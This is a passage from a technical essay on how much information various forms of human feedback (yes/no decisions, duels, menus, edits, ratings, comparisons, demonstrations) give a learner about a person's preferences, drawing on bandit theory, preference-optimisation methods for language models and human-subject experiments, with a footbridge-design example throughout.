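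Gajane and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret is of order √(KT ln K). With a hundred designs, this is within a factor of about 2.1 of the limit, ignoring constants. Duels never reveal the value of a single design, so the algorithm instead estimates how much better each design is than the algorithm's average choice, which is enough to find the best one.

So a learner that sees only which design won can find the best design about as fast as one that sees a score. This result is weaker than it sounds. The bounds leave out constant factors, and the last section showed that the position of the bar alone can change a constant by a factor of 44. They also concern finding one good design, which a solver can do without learning most of the engineer's twenty weights. The rewards in the classic bandit problem are also noisy and may be only ones and zeros, so the "score" in these theorems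 can be an accept-or-discard decision.

The result also assumes that each design has a fixed value, regardless of which design it is compared with. If an engineer prefers A to B for its looks, B to C for its price and C to A for its width, no design is best and regret has no clear meaning. Gajane and colleagues mention a dataset of web-search rankings in which no ranking method beats all the others. The assumption of a linear link matters less, because Ailon and colleagues extend the guarantee for MultiSBM to other links, provided that the advantages of one design over another are roughly additive.

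### Duels and decisions in the same problem

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, let a learner have both kinds of feedback. In each round it gets a reward of 1 or 0 for one option, which amounts to an accept-or-discard decision, and the result of a duel between two options. They proved that a learner with low regret must gather a minimum amount of evidence about each inferior option, and that evidence of both kinds counts towards it. If the inferior design only ever duels with the best one, the condition for large T is roughly

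N · kl(p, p*) + M · kl(q, ½) ≥ ln T

N is the number of decisions on the inferior design, and M is the number of duels. The engineer accepts the inferior design with probability p and the best one with probability p*. The inferior design wins a duel with probability q. The function kl(p, r) = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) measures how much evidence one answer gives, on average, that a probability is p rather than r.

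Wang and colleagues leave the link between acceptance and winning almost entirely open. With the logistic model, and the same β for both kinds of answer, the formula gives these numbers for 10,000 rounds:

| Acceptance rate, inferior and best design | Chance that the best design wins the duel | Decisions needed if there are no duels | Duels needed if there are no decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 60% | about 450 | about 460 |
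| 1% and 2% | 67% | about 2,950 | about 160 |

Near the bar, a duel and a decision are almost equally informative, but far below it, one duel is as informative as about nineteen decisions. Wang and colleagues also proved that, to minimize regret, a learner should normally use only one kind of feedback for each inferior option, whichever adds less regret.

### Menus of more than two designs

An engineer can respond to eight designs in several ways. Picking the best gives at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Saying yes or no to each gives at most 8 bits. A full ranking is one of 40,320 possible orders, so it gives at most 15.3 bits. Comparing all 28 pairs would give less than 28 bits if the engineer is consistent, because many of the answers follow from the others.

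The ranking still doesn't show where the engineer's bar for an acceptable design is. The engineer could add it by drawing a line under the last acceptable design. The line has nine possible positions, which raises the maximum to 18.5 bits. When the engineer picks one of the eight designs instead of ranking them, adding a "none of these" button raises the maximum only from 3 bits to 3.2, but every answer then gives information about the bar. Picking a design shows that it is good enough, and pressing the button shows that none of the eight is.

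These are upper limits, and people choose less reliably from long menus. Shah and colleagues cite advice to offer no more than seven options at a time. They proved that, for menus of a fixed size, picking the best of several options improves the estimate by only a constant factor over comparing pairs.

Developers of language models often build their training data from such menus. A model writes N answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the log pairs it with one of the losers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from this, in the simple case where the judge makes no mistakes and the losing answer is an independent draw from the same model. Let F(y) be the share of the model's answers that are no better than y. The learned gap between two answers is then roughly

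N · ln(F(y) / F(y′))

The inferred order of the answers is correct, but the inferred gap between two answers depends on how they rank among the model's own answers, not on how much better the judge thinks one is. Suppose a footbridge solver proposes many designs that fall between the truss and the arch in quality. The engineer will then seem to prefer the arch more strongly than if the solver had proposed few such designs, even though the engineer's priorities are the same. An observer who ignores how the solver generated the options will therefore misjudge the strength of the preference.

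A larger N widens these gaps and makes the order easier to learn from a few labels. But the winners are then nearly always excellent, so the data contain few comparisons between middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend large menus when labels are scarce and small ones when they are plentiful. In their simulations, menus of two did at least as well as larger ones with 8,192 or more labels, and beat menus of eight by up to ten percentage points with 131,072 labels. With answers from a real language model, 2,048 picks from menus of sixteen gave the same accuracy as 8,192 picks from menus of two.

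That is a quarter as many labels, and a pick from sixteen can carry four times as many bits as a pick from two. The exact match is probably luck, since the log kept only one loser from each menu. The judge was also another AI model, which does not tire of reading sixteen answers. Finding the best of sixteen by knockout takes a person fifteen comparisons. (Pukdee and colleagues put it at log₂ N, or four, but that is the number of rounds.)

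### Training language models on single labels

Training methods for language models also divide into those that use pairs of answers and those that use verdicts on single answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, uses pairs. It gives each answer a score r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. It then puts the scores of the preferred and rejected answers into the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between them, so anything that raises both scores equally has no effect.

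Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), from 2024, needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each answer. For a desirable answer it tries to increase

1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r − z₀)))

and for an undesirable one it reverses the sign of the bracket. This has the shape of the acceptance formula, with z₀ in the place of the bar. But z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point, so KTO never estimates the bar of the people who gave the labels. The method can also give the two labels different weights, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends it for limited or lopsided feedback. Weights can stop the commoner label from dominating the training, though they can't add information that the labels lack.

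Single labels and pairs can lead to much the same training objective. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes BCO, a successor to KTO that implicitly minimises the DPO loss by training a classifier on yes-or-no labels. In practice, results depend on how the training uses the data. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods under the same conditions in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Four, including DPO, use the difference between the two answers in a pair. The other four separately raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's. KTO was not among the eight, but this second group treats each answer much as KTO does.

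On an 8-billion-parameter language model, the four pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of contests on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, while the four separate methods won 13.5% to 17.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same split. On an easy summarising task with a smaller model, nearly all the methods won more than 90% of contests, and the two groups hardly differed.

Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation is that some prompts attract higher scores than others whatever the answer. These differences cancel within each pair in a pairwise method, whereas a separate method uses part of the model's capacity to correct for them. They think this matters most for tasks of medium difficulty, because easy tasks leave capacity to spare and on very hard ones neither kind of method has enough to do well.

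All eight methods in these experiments learned from the same pairs, so the results do not show that a real yes or no is worth less than a real comparison. *Humanline* (2025) similarly splits DPO's pairs in two to get data for KTO. Suppose an engineer prefers bridge A to B and B to C. Splitting those pairs labels B undesirable once and desirable once, although the engineer was consistent and may well have accepted all three. A separate verdict on B would have shown whether B met the engineer's standard. A label from a split pair doesn't show that, and it no longer records which bridge B was compared with.

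## Edits, and the difference between "wrong" and the right answer

In a comparison, the solver supplies both designs, but an engineer who edits a design supplies the second one, which may be a bridge the solver would never have proposed. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, studied how a language model can learn from a log of such edits. They note that a single edit contains several kinds of feedback that researchers usually study separately.

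### What an edit contains

Suppose the solver proposes a design y for a site x, and the engineer returns y′.

- If y′ is the same as y, the engineer has in effect accepted it. Misra and colleagues call this an empty edit.
- If y′ is different, the pair amounts to a comparison that y′ has won.
- The size of the change works as a score, which is 0 for an empty edit and rises with the amount of work.
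- The new version is an example of what the engineer wants.

An observer who has both versions can work out all four, but nobody can reconstruct y′ from a yes or no, a comparison or a score.

In practice, edits are a fairly rough guide to whether someone would have accepted the original. An engineer who changes a design may only be polishing work they would have accepted, and one who leaves it unchanged may not fully approve of it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to edit AI-written paragraphs until the text reflected their own political opinions. The writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly slightly. They generally disliked the idea of AI making their views seem more extreme, yet readers found the resulting paragraphs more extreme than ones the same people had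 written unaided. Warning a second group about such effects made no reliable difference to how often they edited.

The size of an edit is also a rough score. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had 30 people rate AI-written summaries for suitability and then revise them. The correlation between the rating and the size of the edit was −0.32. By a rough conversion, the size of an edit gives about 0.08 bits of information about the rating. A long rewrite may be a matter of taste, while changing one digit in a load table may correct an error that would make a bridge dangerous. Gröner and Chiou also excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, taking this as a sign that they were not trying. In a simple log, the same behaviour would have counted as 16 acceptances.

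### How many bits an edit holds

Suppose the solver writes a 200-word description of each bridge, and the engineer replaces five of the words, drawing on a vocabulary of 10,000. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five places out of 200, and 10,000 options for each place. The ceiling is

log₂ C(200, 5) + 5 · log₂ 10,000 = 31.24 + 66.44 = 97.68 bits

where C(200, 5) is the number of ways to choose the places. This is far above the 1 bit of a yes or no. It is also more than the 60 bits in the engineer's whole set of hidden priorities, so a good part of it must be about something else.

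One reason is that the ceiling treats every place and every word as equally likely. People tend to change words in runs, and the rest of the sentence limits which words fit. If the five words are next to each other, there are only 196 possible places, so their position carries 7.6 bits instead of 31. If the context narrows each new word to 50 candidates, the words carry 28 bits instead of 66. The whole edit then carries about 36 bits.

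Much of that has nothing to do with the engineer's priorities. Someone who knew those priorities still couldn't predict whether the engineer would write "build" or "construct", so those bits don't count towards the mutual information. Corrections that every engineer would make, such as fixing a misspelt river name or a wrong span, don't count either.

To measure only what an edit reveals about priorities, we can ignore the words and assume that an edit can only raise one of the truss's twenty scores by one point. The engineer makes no mistakes and raises the feature with the greatest weight, choosing at random if several are tied. With twenty possible edits, an edit can reveal at most 4.3 bits. If each weight has one of eight equally likely levels, as before, the random choice between tied features accounts for 1.2 of those bits on average, and the other 3.1 are about the priorities. If half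 of all edits are corrections that anyone would make, and the observer can recognise them, the average drops to about 1.5 bits. An edit in this example therefore reveals about as much as a few well-chosen yes-or-no answers, far fewer than a hundred.

Real edits may be cruder than the 200-word example suggests. In one of Gröner and Chiou's groups, all eight people seemed to revise the summaries by cutting sentences, with little or no rephrasing. For a ten-sentence summary, the choice of which sentences to keep conveys at most 10 bits of information. If people edit only 23% of outputs, as Röttger and colleagues' writers did, then more than three quarters of the log consists of unchanged outputs, which convey no more information than an acceptance does.

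### Guessing when only one answer is right

An edit is most valuable, compared with a discard, when there is just one right answer. Suppose the engineer has one of N designs in mind, all equally likely, and the solver proposes them one at a time. If the engineer responds to a wrong proposal by naming the right design, one proposal is enough. If the engineer only says "wrong", the solver can cross off one design and try again. Daniely and Halbertal (2018), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, prove that no strategy averages fewer than (N − 1)/2 wrong guesses. The first guess is wrong with probability (N − 1)/N, and the solver then faces the same problem with one design fewer, so the average is

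(N − 1)/N · (1 + (N − 2)/2) = (N − 1)/2

With 1,000 designs, that makes about 500 wrong guesses. The right answer is worth 9.97 bits, and the first "wrong" about 0.0014.

A learner usually faces a series of different cases, and what it learns from one helps with the next. Suppose each new river crossing has K possible designs, one of which is right. The engineer picks the right one by a rule the solver doesn't know, but the solver has a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. If the crossings come at random from a fixed source, the solver can make do with only "right" and "wrong" by guessing at random. About one guess in K is right, and each right guess reveals the full answer, so the solver needs about K times as many crossings as it would if it were told the right design each time.

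Daniely and Halbertal studied the harder case in which an adversary chooses the crossings. Let L be the largest number of errors that the adversary can force on the best learner that hears the right answer every time and does not use chance. (Its technical name is the Littlestone dimension.) Using chance can at best halve that number. Daniely and Halbertal's algorithm hears only "right" or "wrong" and makes fewer than 4K · ln K · L errors, so the number of errors grows by a factor of at most

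8K · ln K

For some sets of rules, the factor is at least (K − 1)/2, where K is the number of possible designs. With 100 designs, the worst-case factor is between about 50 and 3,700.

The proof relies on a number called the capacity, which measures how much error the surviving rules could still cause. It starts at K²ᴸ and cannot fall below 1 while the true rule survives. The algorithm chooses its guesses so that every error removes at least 1/(2K) of the remaining capacity. After 4K · ln K · L errors the capacity would be below 1, which is impossible, so the algorithm must make fewer errors than that.

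Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, removed the logarithm for learners that may guess at random, proving that the factor is then at most of order K. They also proved that a learner without randomness cannot always avoid the extra log K. Their method runs many copies of a learner designed to be told the right answer. When the feedback contradicts a copy's guess, that copy splits into K new ones, each of which assumes a different right answer. The splitting stops after L levels, which leaves at most Kᴸ copies. In one of these copies every assumption was correct, and the main learner has to work out which copies to follow.

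Even K may be too high, because many of the K designs may be implausible for a given crossing. In *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a nearly exact count of the examples a learner needs when crossings are drawn at random from a fixed source. Roughly, with full answers, the count depends on how many crossings are independently in doubt. With only "right" or "wrong", it depends on the total number of alternatives at those crossings. If three such crossings have 1, 9 and 99 alternatives to the right design, the first number is 3 and the second is 109.

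An accept-or-discard decision is limited more by how unevenly it splits the candidates than by having only two possible answers. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) lets the learner ask whether the right answer belongs to a chosen set. Ten questions that each halve the candidates will identify one design out of 1,024, while asking about one design at a time can take 1,023 questions. An accept-or-discard decision can resemble either kind of question, depending on how often the engineer accepts.

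### When there are few candidate rules

The factor of K also shrinks when the learner has only a few candidate rules. Suppose one of them is perfect, and the learner always guesses the answer predicted by a rule it hasn't yet eliminated. Each error then eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with ten candidate rules makes at most nine errors, whether there are a hundred possible designs or a million.

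Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, extended this idea to the case where no rule is perfect. With |H| candidate rules and T rounds, they proved that the best possible regret, here the number of errors beyond those of the best rule, is of order

min{|H| + √T, √(K · T · log |H|)}

up to logarithmic factors. With full answers it is about √T. Take 10,000 possible designs and a million rounds, and ignore constants and logarithms. Full answers give a regret of about 1,000. With a thousand candidate rules, "right" and "wrong" give about 2,000. With a million candidate rules, they give about 100,000. In the small set, the cost of hearing less is a single payment of about |H|, which matters less and less as the rounds go by.

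A learner with strong prior knowledge loses little by never seeing the right answer. An observer who starts with all 60 bits of uncertainty about the engineer faces about 10¹⁸ possible sets of priorities. One who has already narrowed this to 10 bits faces 1,024, and for that observer "wrong" may be nearly as useful as a correction. Replacing edits with discards therefore gives the most protection when the solver starts with little information about people, and would give much less if its training data already contained a lot about what engineers like.

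The same researchers found a second exception in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (2024). Here wrong guesses during training cost nothing, and only the final rule counts. If no rule is perfect and the learner wants to get within ε of the best one, it needs on the order of

(poly(K) + 1/ε²) · log(|H|/δ)

examples, where poly(K) is some fixed power of K and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For small ε the second term dominates, and it is the same as with full answers, so the price of hearing only "right" or "wrong" settles at a constant. If some rule is perfect, the price stays at order K. Real engineers are inconsistent, which makes the first case the more realistic one, though K can still matter a great deal if the learner doesn't need high precision.

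### Comments that fall in between

An engineer can also say more than "wrong" without redrawing the bridge. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of comment on a solution with L steps and s options per step, where only one complete sequence is right. Their measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest run of attempts in which comments on the earlier attempts still leave the next one's value uncertain. The right-hand column gives the leading term of this measure for a bridge that takes five design decisions with ten options each.

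| What the engineer says | Difficulty grows like | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | sᴸ | 100,000 |
| Where the first error is | s · L | 50 |
| How to correct the first error | L | 5 |
| All the correct steps | a constant | about 1 |

The hidden sequence contains 16.6 bits of information in every row. Most of the improvement comes from pointing to the first error, because the solver can then get each step right before starting on the next. The top row also uses the strictest yes-or-no feedback, which gives four correct steps out of five the same answer as none. The search would be easier if the engineer accepted any bridge with four correct steps.

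Xu and colleagues prove that, by their measure of difficulty, comments are never harder to learn from than a score, provided the comments distinguish good attempts from bad ones at least as well as the score does. But the measure can overstate the difficulty. It can be infinite when a comment names the best action and reveals nothing else about the rewards, even though the learner only has to follow the advice.

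A correct answer can also leave out the information a model needs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, looked at the 29% of training questions on which a language model still failed all four attempts after reinforcement learning. They showed the model its failed solutions and asked it to try again. When the feedback was only that the solution was incorrect, 2.1% of the new attempts were valid. Adding the correct final answer gave 2.0%. A step-by-step critique, written by a model, gave 36.5%. The final answer added information, but the model needed to know where its reasoning had gone wrong. The critique also gave it another model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much a short comment from a person would help.

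### Three theorems about learning from edits

A finished edit contains the right answer only if the engineer fixes everything. Misra and colleagues allow for partial edits with a model of the user. Let c(x, y) be the average size of the user's edit to y, and let π₀ be the language model before training. The ideal model π* keeps edits small without straying too far from π₀:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β)

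Here β sets how strongly the ideal model sticks to the original, and is not the β that measured the engineer's consistency. If q(y′|x, y) is the probability that the user turns y into y′, Misra and colleagues assume that

q(y′|x, y) / q(y|x, y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x)

They call this the balance equation. If the ideal model produces the bridge without a pier four times as often as the truss, the engineer must turn the truss into that bridge four times as often as the reverse. The pairs of original and edited versions then obey the Bradley-Terry model. But the equation is a strong assumption. If an engineer sometimes turns the truss into the better bridge and never does the reverse, the equation holds only if the ideal model never produces the truss.

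The last quantity, γ, is the smallest chance that one edit produces the best possible version, whatever the user started from. Each theorem gives the number of edits, n, that is enough to bring a trained model close to the ideal one, with a chance of failure of at most δ. The shortfall is how much worse the trained model does than the ideal one, and |Π| is the number of models the learner can choose from. The formulas omit constant factors.

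**Imitation** trains the model to reproduce the edited versions. With

n ≥ log(|Π|/δ) / ε²

the shortfall is at most ε plus a term of order min{η · D, η̄ · √D}. D is the distance between the original model and the ideal one, η is 1 − γ for the site where γ is lowest, and η̄ is an average of 1 − γ over all sites. More edits reduce ε but leave the second term as it was.

**Preference learning** uses only the fact that y′ beat y, for example through DPO. The shortfall is at most ε if

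n ≥ C · log(|Π|/δ) / (β² · σ′(−V)² · ε²)

C is small if the logged pairs cover the cases in which candidate models differ. V limits how far apart the model can score two answers, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. The bound has no leftover term, but it can be very large. Raising V from 0 to 5 multiplies it by about 1,400.

**Learning from cost** fits a function that predicts the size of the edit, and then trains the model to keep that prediction low. The shortfall is at most ε if

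n ≥ [log(|Π|/δ) + C*² · d · log(|F|/δ)] / ε²

F is the set of possible cost functions, d measures how complex that set is, and C*² is large if the original model rarely produces the answers that the ideal model favours. This method works best when edit costs follow a simple pattern.

### Why partial edits hurt imitation

Suppose every truss bridge the solver proposes has two faults, a pier in the river and a narrow deck, and the engineer corrects one of them at random. Each edited bridge still has one fault, the pier in half of them and the narrow deck in the rest. A solver that imitates these bridges will keep proposing ones with a single fault, however many edits it is trained on. Preference learning instead uses the direction of each change: removing the pier was an improvement, and so was widening the deck. A solver that combines the two will propose a bridge with no pier and a wide deck,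 even though none of the edited bridges had both.

Misra and colleagues tested this with two writing tasks adapted from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao and colleagues, 2024). One language model wrote summaries or emails, and another played a user with hidden style preferences, such as "structured" or "respectful". The strong user edited each text to meet every preference that applied, while the weak user edited for only some of them. The researchers collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails with each user. They tested every trained model on 200 new texts, always with the strong user. The table gives the mean edit cost, which is the number of word-level changes divided by the length of the text, so lower is better.

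| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

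On summaries, imitation removed over 40% of the edit cost when trained on complete edits, and almost none when trained on partial ones. Partial edits did not harm preference learning in this way, which fits the first two theorems. It is less clear whether preference learning beats imitation on partial edits. Its lead on summaries was small compared with the variation between runs, and it vanished when a different language model simulated the user at test time (0.78 against 0.77). It kept its lead on emails. With the strong user's summaries, preference learning did worse than no training at all. Misra and colleagues found that its models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the output had to be trimmed. They did not run the method that learns from cost, because it was hard to implement.

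The fourth row matters most for measuring what an edit reveals. On summaries, the same edits gave a cost of 0.54 with one method, 1.08 with the other, and 0.21 with both together. A poor result from one training method is therefore weak evidence that the edits contained little information.

People may edit quite differently from these simulated users. Gröner and Chiou gave similar summary tasks to people and to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model's revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), while people's averaged 88. In the simulation, two methods that learned from edits beat the baseline after one edit. With people, only one of the two improved significantly over ten summaries, and the eight people using it were the ones who mostly cut sentences.

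### Slightly better answers

An older theory deals with partial edits from the start. In coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, introduced, the user returns something a little better than what the system proposed, and it need not be the best. If A is the proposal, A′ the edited version and A* the best design, the edit is α-informative when

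V(A′) − V(A) ≥ α · (V(A*) − V(A))

An engineer with α = 0.1 closes at least a tenth of the gap each time. The solver doesn't need to know α. It starts with all its weights at zero, proposes the design that its current weights rate highest, and adds the difference between the two lists of scores to those weights. If the engineer's edit raises the score for a clear river by 6 and lowers the score for cheapness by 3, the solver adds 6 to the first weight and subtracts 3 from the second. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that the average regret over T rounds is at most

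2R‖w‖ / (α√T)

where R is the greatest possible length of a design's list of scores, as a vector, and ‖w‖ is the length of the engineer's true weights. Edits that fall short of α add a further term.

In the proof, the length of the solver's weights after T edits is at most 2R√T, because the solver always proposes the design that its weights rate highest, so no edit pushes them further in the direction they already point. Each edit increases their overlap with the engineer's true weights by exactly the value it adds. The overlap cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the total value the edits add is at most 2R‖w‖√T, where ‖w‖ is the length of the true weights. Each edit adds at least α times the regret for that round, so dividing by αT gives the bound.

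Partial edits therefore slow this learner down but don't stop it. To guarantee the same average regret, an engineer with α = 0.1 has to make a hundred times as many edits as one who always returns the best design. Partial edits weaken Misra and colleagues' imitation bound more, partly because it assumes a fixed log, in which every edit starts from the original model's output. A coactive solver updates after each edit, so the next edit starts from a better design. Shivaswamy and Joachims also showed that no method can guarantee an average regret below order 1/√T, even with perfect corrections. Their worst case has as many features as rounds, so a solver with only twenty weights to learn might do better.

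*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extended the theory to experts who can make only small, local improvements, and measured how much effort those improvements took. The simple update rule remained quite effective.

A system can collect rough edits of this kind from ordinary clicks, even if it has no edit button. Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students answering questions with Google, and moved every result that a student had clicked to the top of the list. Judged by separate relevance ratings, the new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the ranking had not changed. The inferred rankings remained accurate when the experimenters had secretly reversed Google's top ten results.

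## What experiments found when people or simulated users gave several forms of feedback

The number of bits in a response depends on how often people answer wrongly, and only experiments can show whether they make more mistakes with one form of response than with another. For *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven such experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. They randomly gave each participant one of two versions of the same task. In one version, participants answered questions with numbers, such as the distance between two cities. In the other, they saw the questions in pairs and chose which had the larger answer.

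To measure both versions the same way, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive scores was larger. They then counted how often the order was wrong, treating a tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
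| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing led to fewer errors and took less time than giving numbers in every task, although the group's 2015 paper reports fewer errors in six of seven. In the distance task, people who gave numbers put the distances in the right order barely more often than chance. The times are for whole tasks, and one comparison covers two questions, so the time saved per answer may be smaller. Everyone also earned the same 20 cents however long they took, so they had a reason to hurry through the slower version.

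Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so their "errors" are the share of answers on which participants disagreed. Some of this disagreement presumably reflects differences in taste. These two tasks are the most like reviewing footbridges, and comparing did only slightly better on them.

### Why a comparison can beat two scores

These results seem to contradict the data processing inequality, a theorem that nothing computed from a set of data can contain more information about an unknown quantity than the data themselves. A comparison can be computed from two scores, so it should never contain more information than the scores do.

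The theorem holds only if the comparison is computed from the scores, and people don't seem to compare that way. Someone can be sure that Chicago is closer to Detroit than to Los Angeles with no idea of either distance. Shah and colleagues conclude that people use a different mental process for each kind of question, so the errors differ too.

This weakens the earlier result that a score never reveals less than a yes or no. The model of ratings assumed that both came from the same impression of the design. If engineers judge differently when they have to produce a number, the result is no longer guaranteed. None of the seven tasks included a plain yes or no, so it is unclear how much this matters for accept-or-discard decisions.

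Shah and colleagues also asked how low the noise in comparisons must be for comparing to win. Suppose people give n answers about d designs, and that the errors are normal, with standard deviation σ_c for a score and σ_o for a comparison. If the scores are spread evenly over the designs, the mean squared error per design is

d · σ_c² / n

If the comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs and n is large, the best method's error in the worst case lies between

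0.0008 · κ · d · σ_o² / n and (5/κ²) · d · σ_o² / n

where κ depends on how far apart the values can be, relative to the noise, and is never more than ¼. As in the group's later paper, the two errors differ only by a constant factor. That factor depends on the noise, so collecting more answers doesn't change which method is better.

These bounds are too far apart to locate the crossover. Because κ is at most ¼, the upper bound is at least 80 · d · σ_o²/n, and the theorem guarantees that comparing beats scoring only if σ_o is less than about a ninth of σ_c. The Fisher information from the section on ratings gives a more useful threshold for designs of nearly equal value, where comparing wins if σ_o is less than about 1.13 σ_c. If people compared by subtracting one noisy score from another, σ_o would be 1.41 σ_c and scoring would win. For comparing to win, seeing the designs side by side has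 to remove about a fifth of that noise. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of noise on a few questions with known answers before choosing a method.

They also tested how well each method recovers the actual quantities. They repeatedly drew five people from each version of three tasks and estimated all the answers from those five people's responses. For distances, the squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.44 with comparisons and 0.51 with scores. For spelling mistakes, scores had the lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but this difference is far smaller than the variation between draws, and the people who scored had taken 3.6 times as long.

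### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Robotics researchers have compared more forms of feedback, usually with simulated people. They often include demonstrations, in which a person shows the whole behaviour without reacting to a proposal. For example, an engineer who draws a footbridge from scratch gives a demonstration. Of the four footbridge responses, a complete edit is the most similar to this.

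Around 2020, the usual advice was to begin with demonstrations and then ask for comparisons. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved that this order yields the most information in their setting. The robot chooses which comparisons to ask for, and it can choose better ones after seeing a demonstration. They also warned against questions that are ideal in theory but too hard for people to answer. Suppose a self-driving car needs to learn its owner's preferred merging speed, which is between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would halve the range and yield a full bit of information, but only if the owner could tell the two speeds apart.

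Jeon and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated a robot crossing coloured grids. The robot had to learn three hidden weights, one for each colour component, from ten responses that contained no mistakes. Demonstrations narrowed the possible weights quickly and then added little. Comparisons were slower but had narrowed them further by the end. When the robot chose whichever form of feedback it expected to narrow the weights most, it learned as quickly at first as it did from demonstrations and later became as precise as it did with comparisons.

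Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, help explain why further demonstrations stop adding information. They studied an ideal teacher who knows the true reward weights and never makes a mistake. With five responses of each form, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate weights and emergency stops the fewest. With unlimited responses, comparisons ruled out the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

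A demonstration reveals a lot at once because it shows that one option beats every alternative from the same starting point, but it doesn't rank the alternatives. Unlimited comparisons can rank every option. For example, two engineers who would draw the same bridge for every site could still disagree about the second-best one, and only comparisons would show this. The early studies used very small learners, but this limit on demonstrations applies to a learner of any size.

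Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave some weights undetermined. For example, if every site is a dry gully, no form of feedback will show how much the engineer cares about keeping a river clear.

The ranking also depends on who picks the questions. In a simulated world with lava, emergency stops beat comparisons when the learner got its feedback at random. Stops tended to happen just before the robot stepped into lava, which was by far the worst outcome, while most random pairs of routes didn't differ in their contact with lava. A stop also shows when things were about to go wrong, whereas a discard doesn't show which part of a bridge is at fault.

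### Careless people make comparisons more valuable

The demonstrations in these two studies were perfect, but Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people who make mistakes. These simulated people followed the common choice formula, with the same consistency β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. Demonstrations revealed the most when β was high, and comparisons revealed the most when it was low.

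They explain this with a small example that also works for footbridges. Suppose the engineer has one strong taste, equally likely to be for steel, timber, arches or flat decks, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. A catalogue holds 44 bridges, with one bold bridge and ten mild ones for each taste. A bold bridge is worth 3 to an engineer with the matching taste and −3 to one with the opposite taste. A mild bridge is worth 1 or −1. Bridges meant for a taste in shape are worth 0 to an engineer who cares only about material, and vice versa.

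The engineer can either choose freely from the whole catalogue, which corresponds to a demonstration, or compare two bold opposites, such as the steel bridge and the timber one. These are the average amounts of information for several levels of consistency:

| Consistency, β | Free choice from 44 bridges | Comparison of two bold opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.16 bits | 0.36 bits |
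| 1 | 0.66 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 3 | 1.98 bits | 0.50 bits |

A careless engineer with a free choice usually picks one of the forty mild bridges, which reveals very little. The comparison excludes those bridges, but half the time it is about material when the engineer cares about shape, or the reverse, so it can never yield more than half a bit on average. In Ghosal and colleagues' own version, the more informative form of feedback changed near β = 1.

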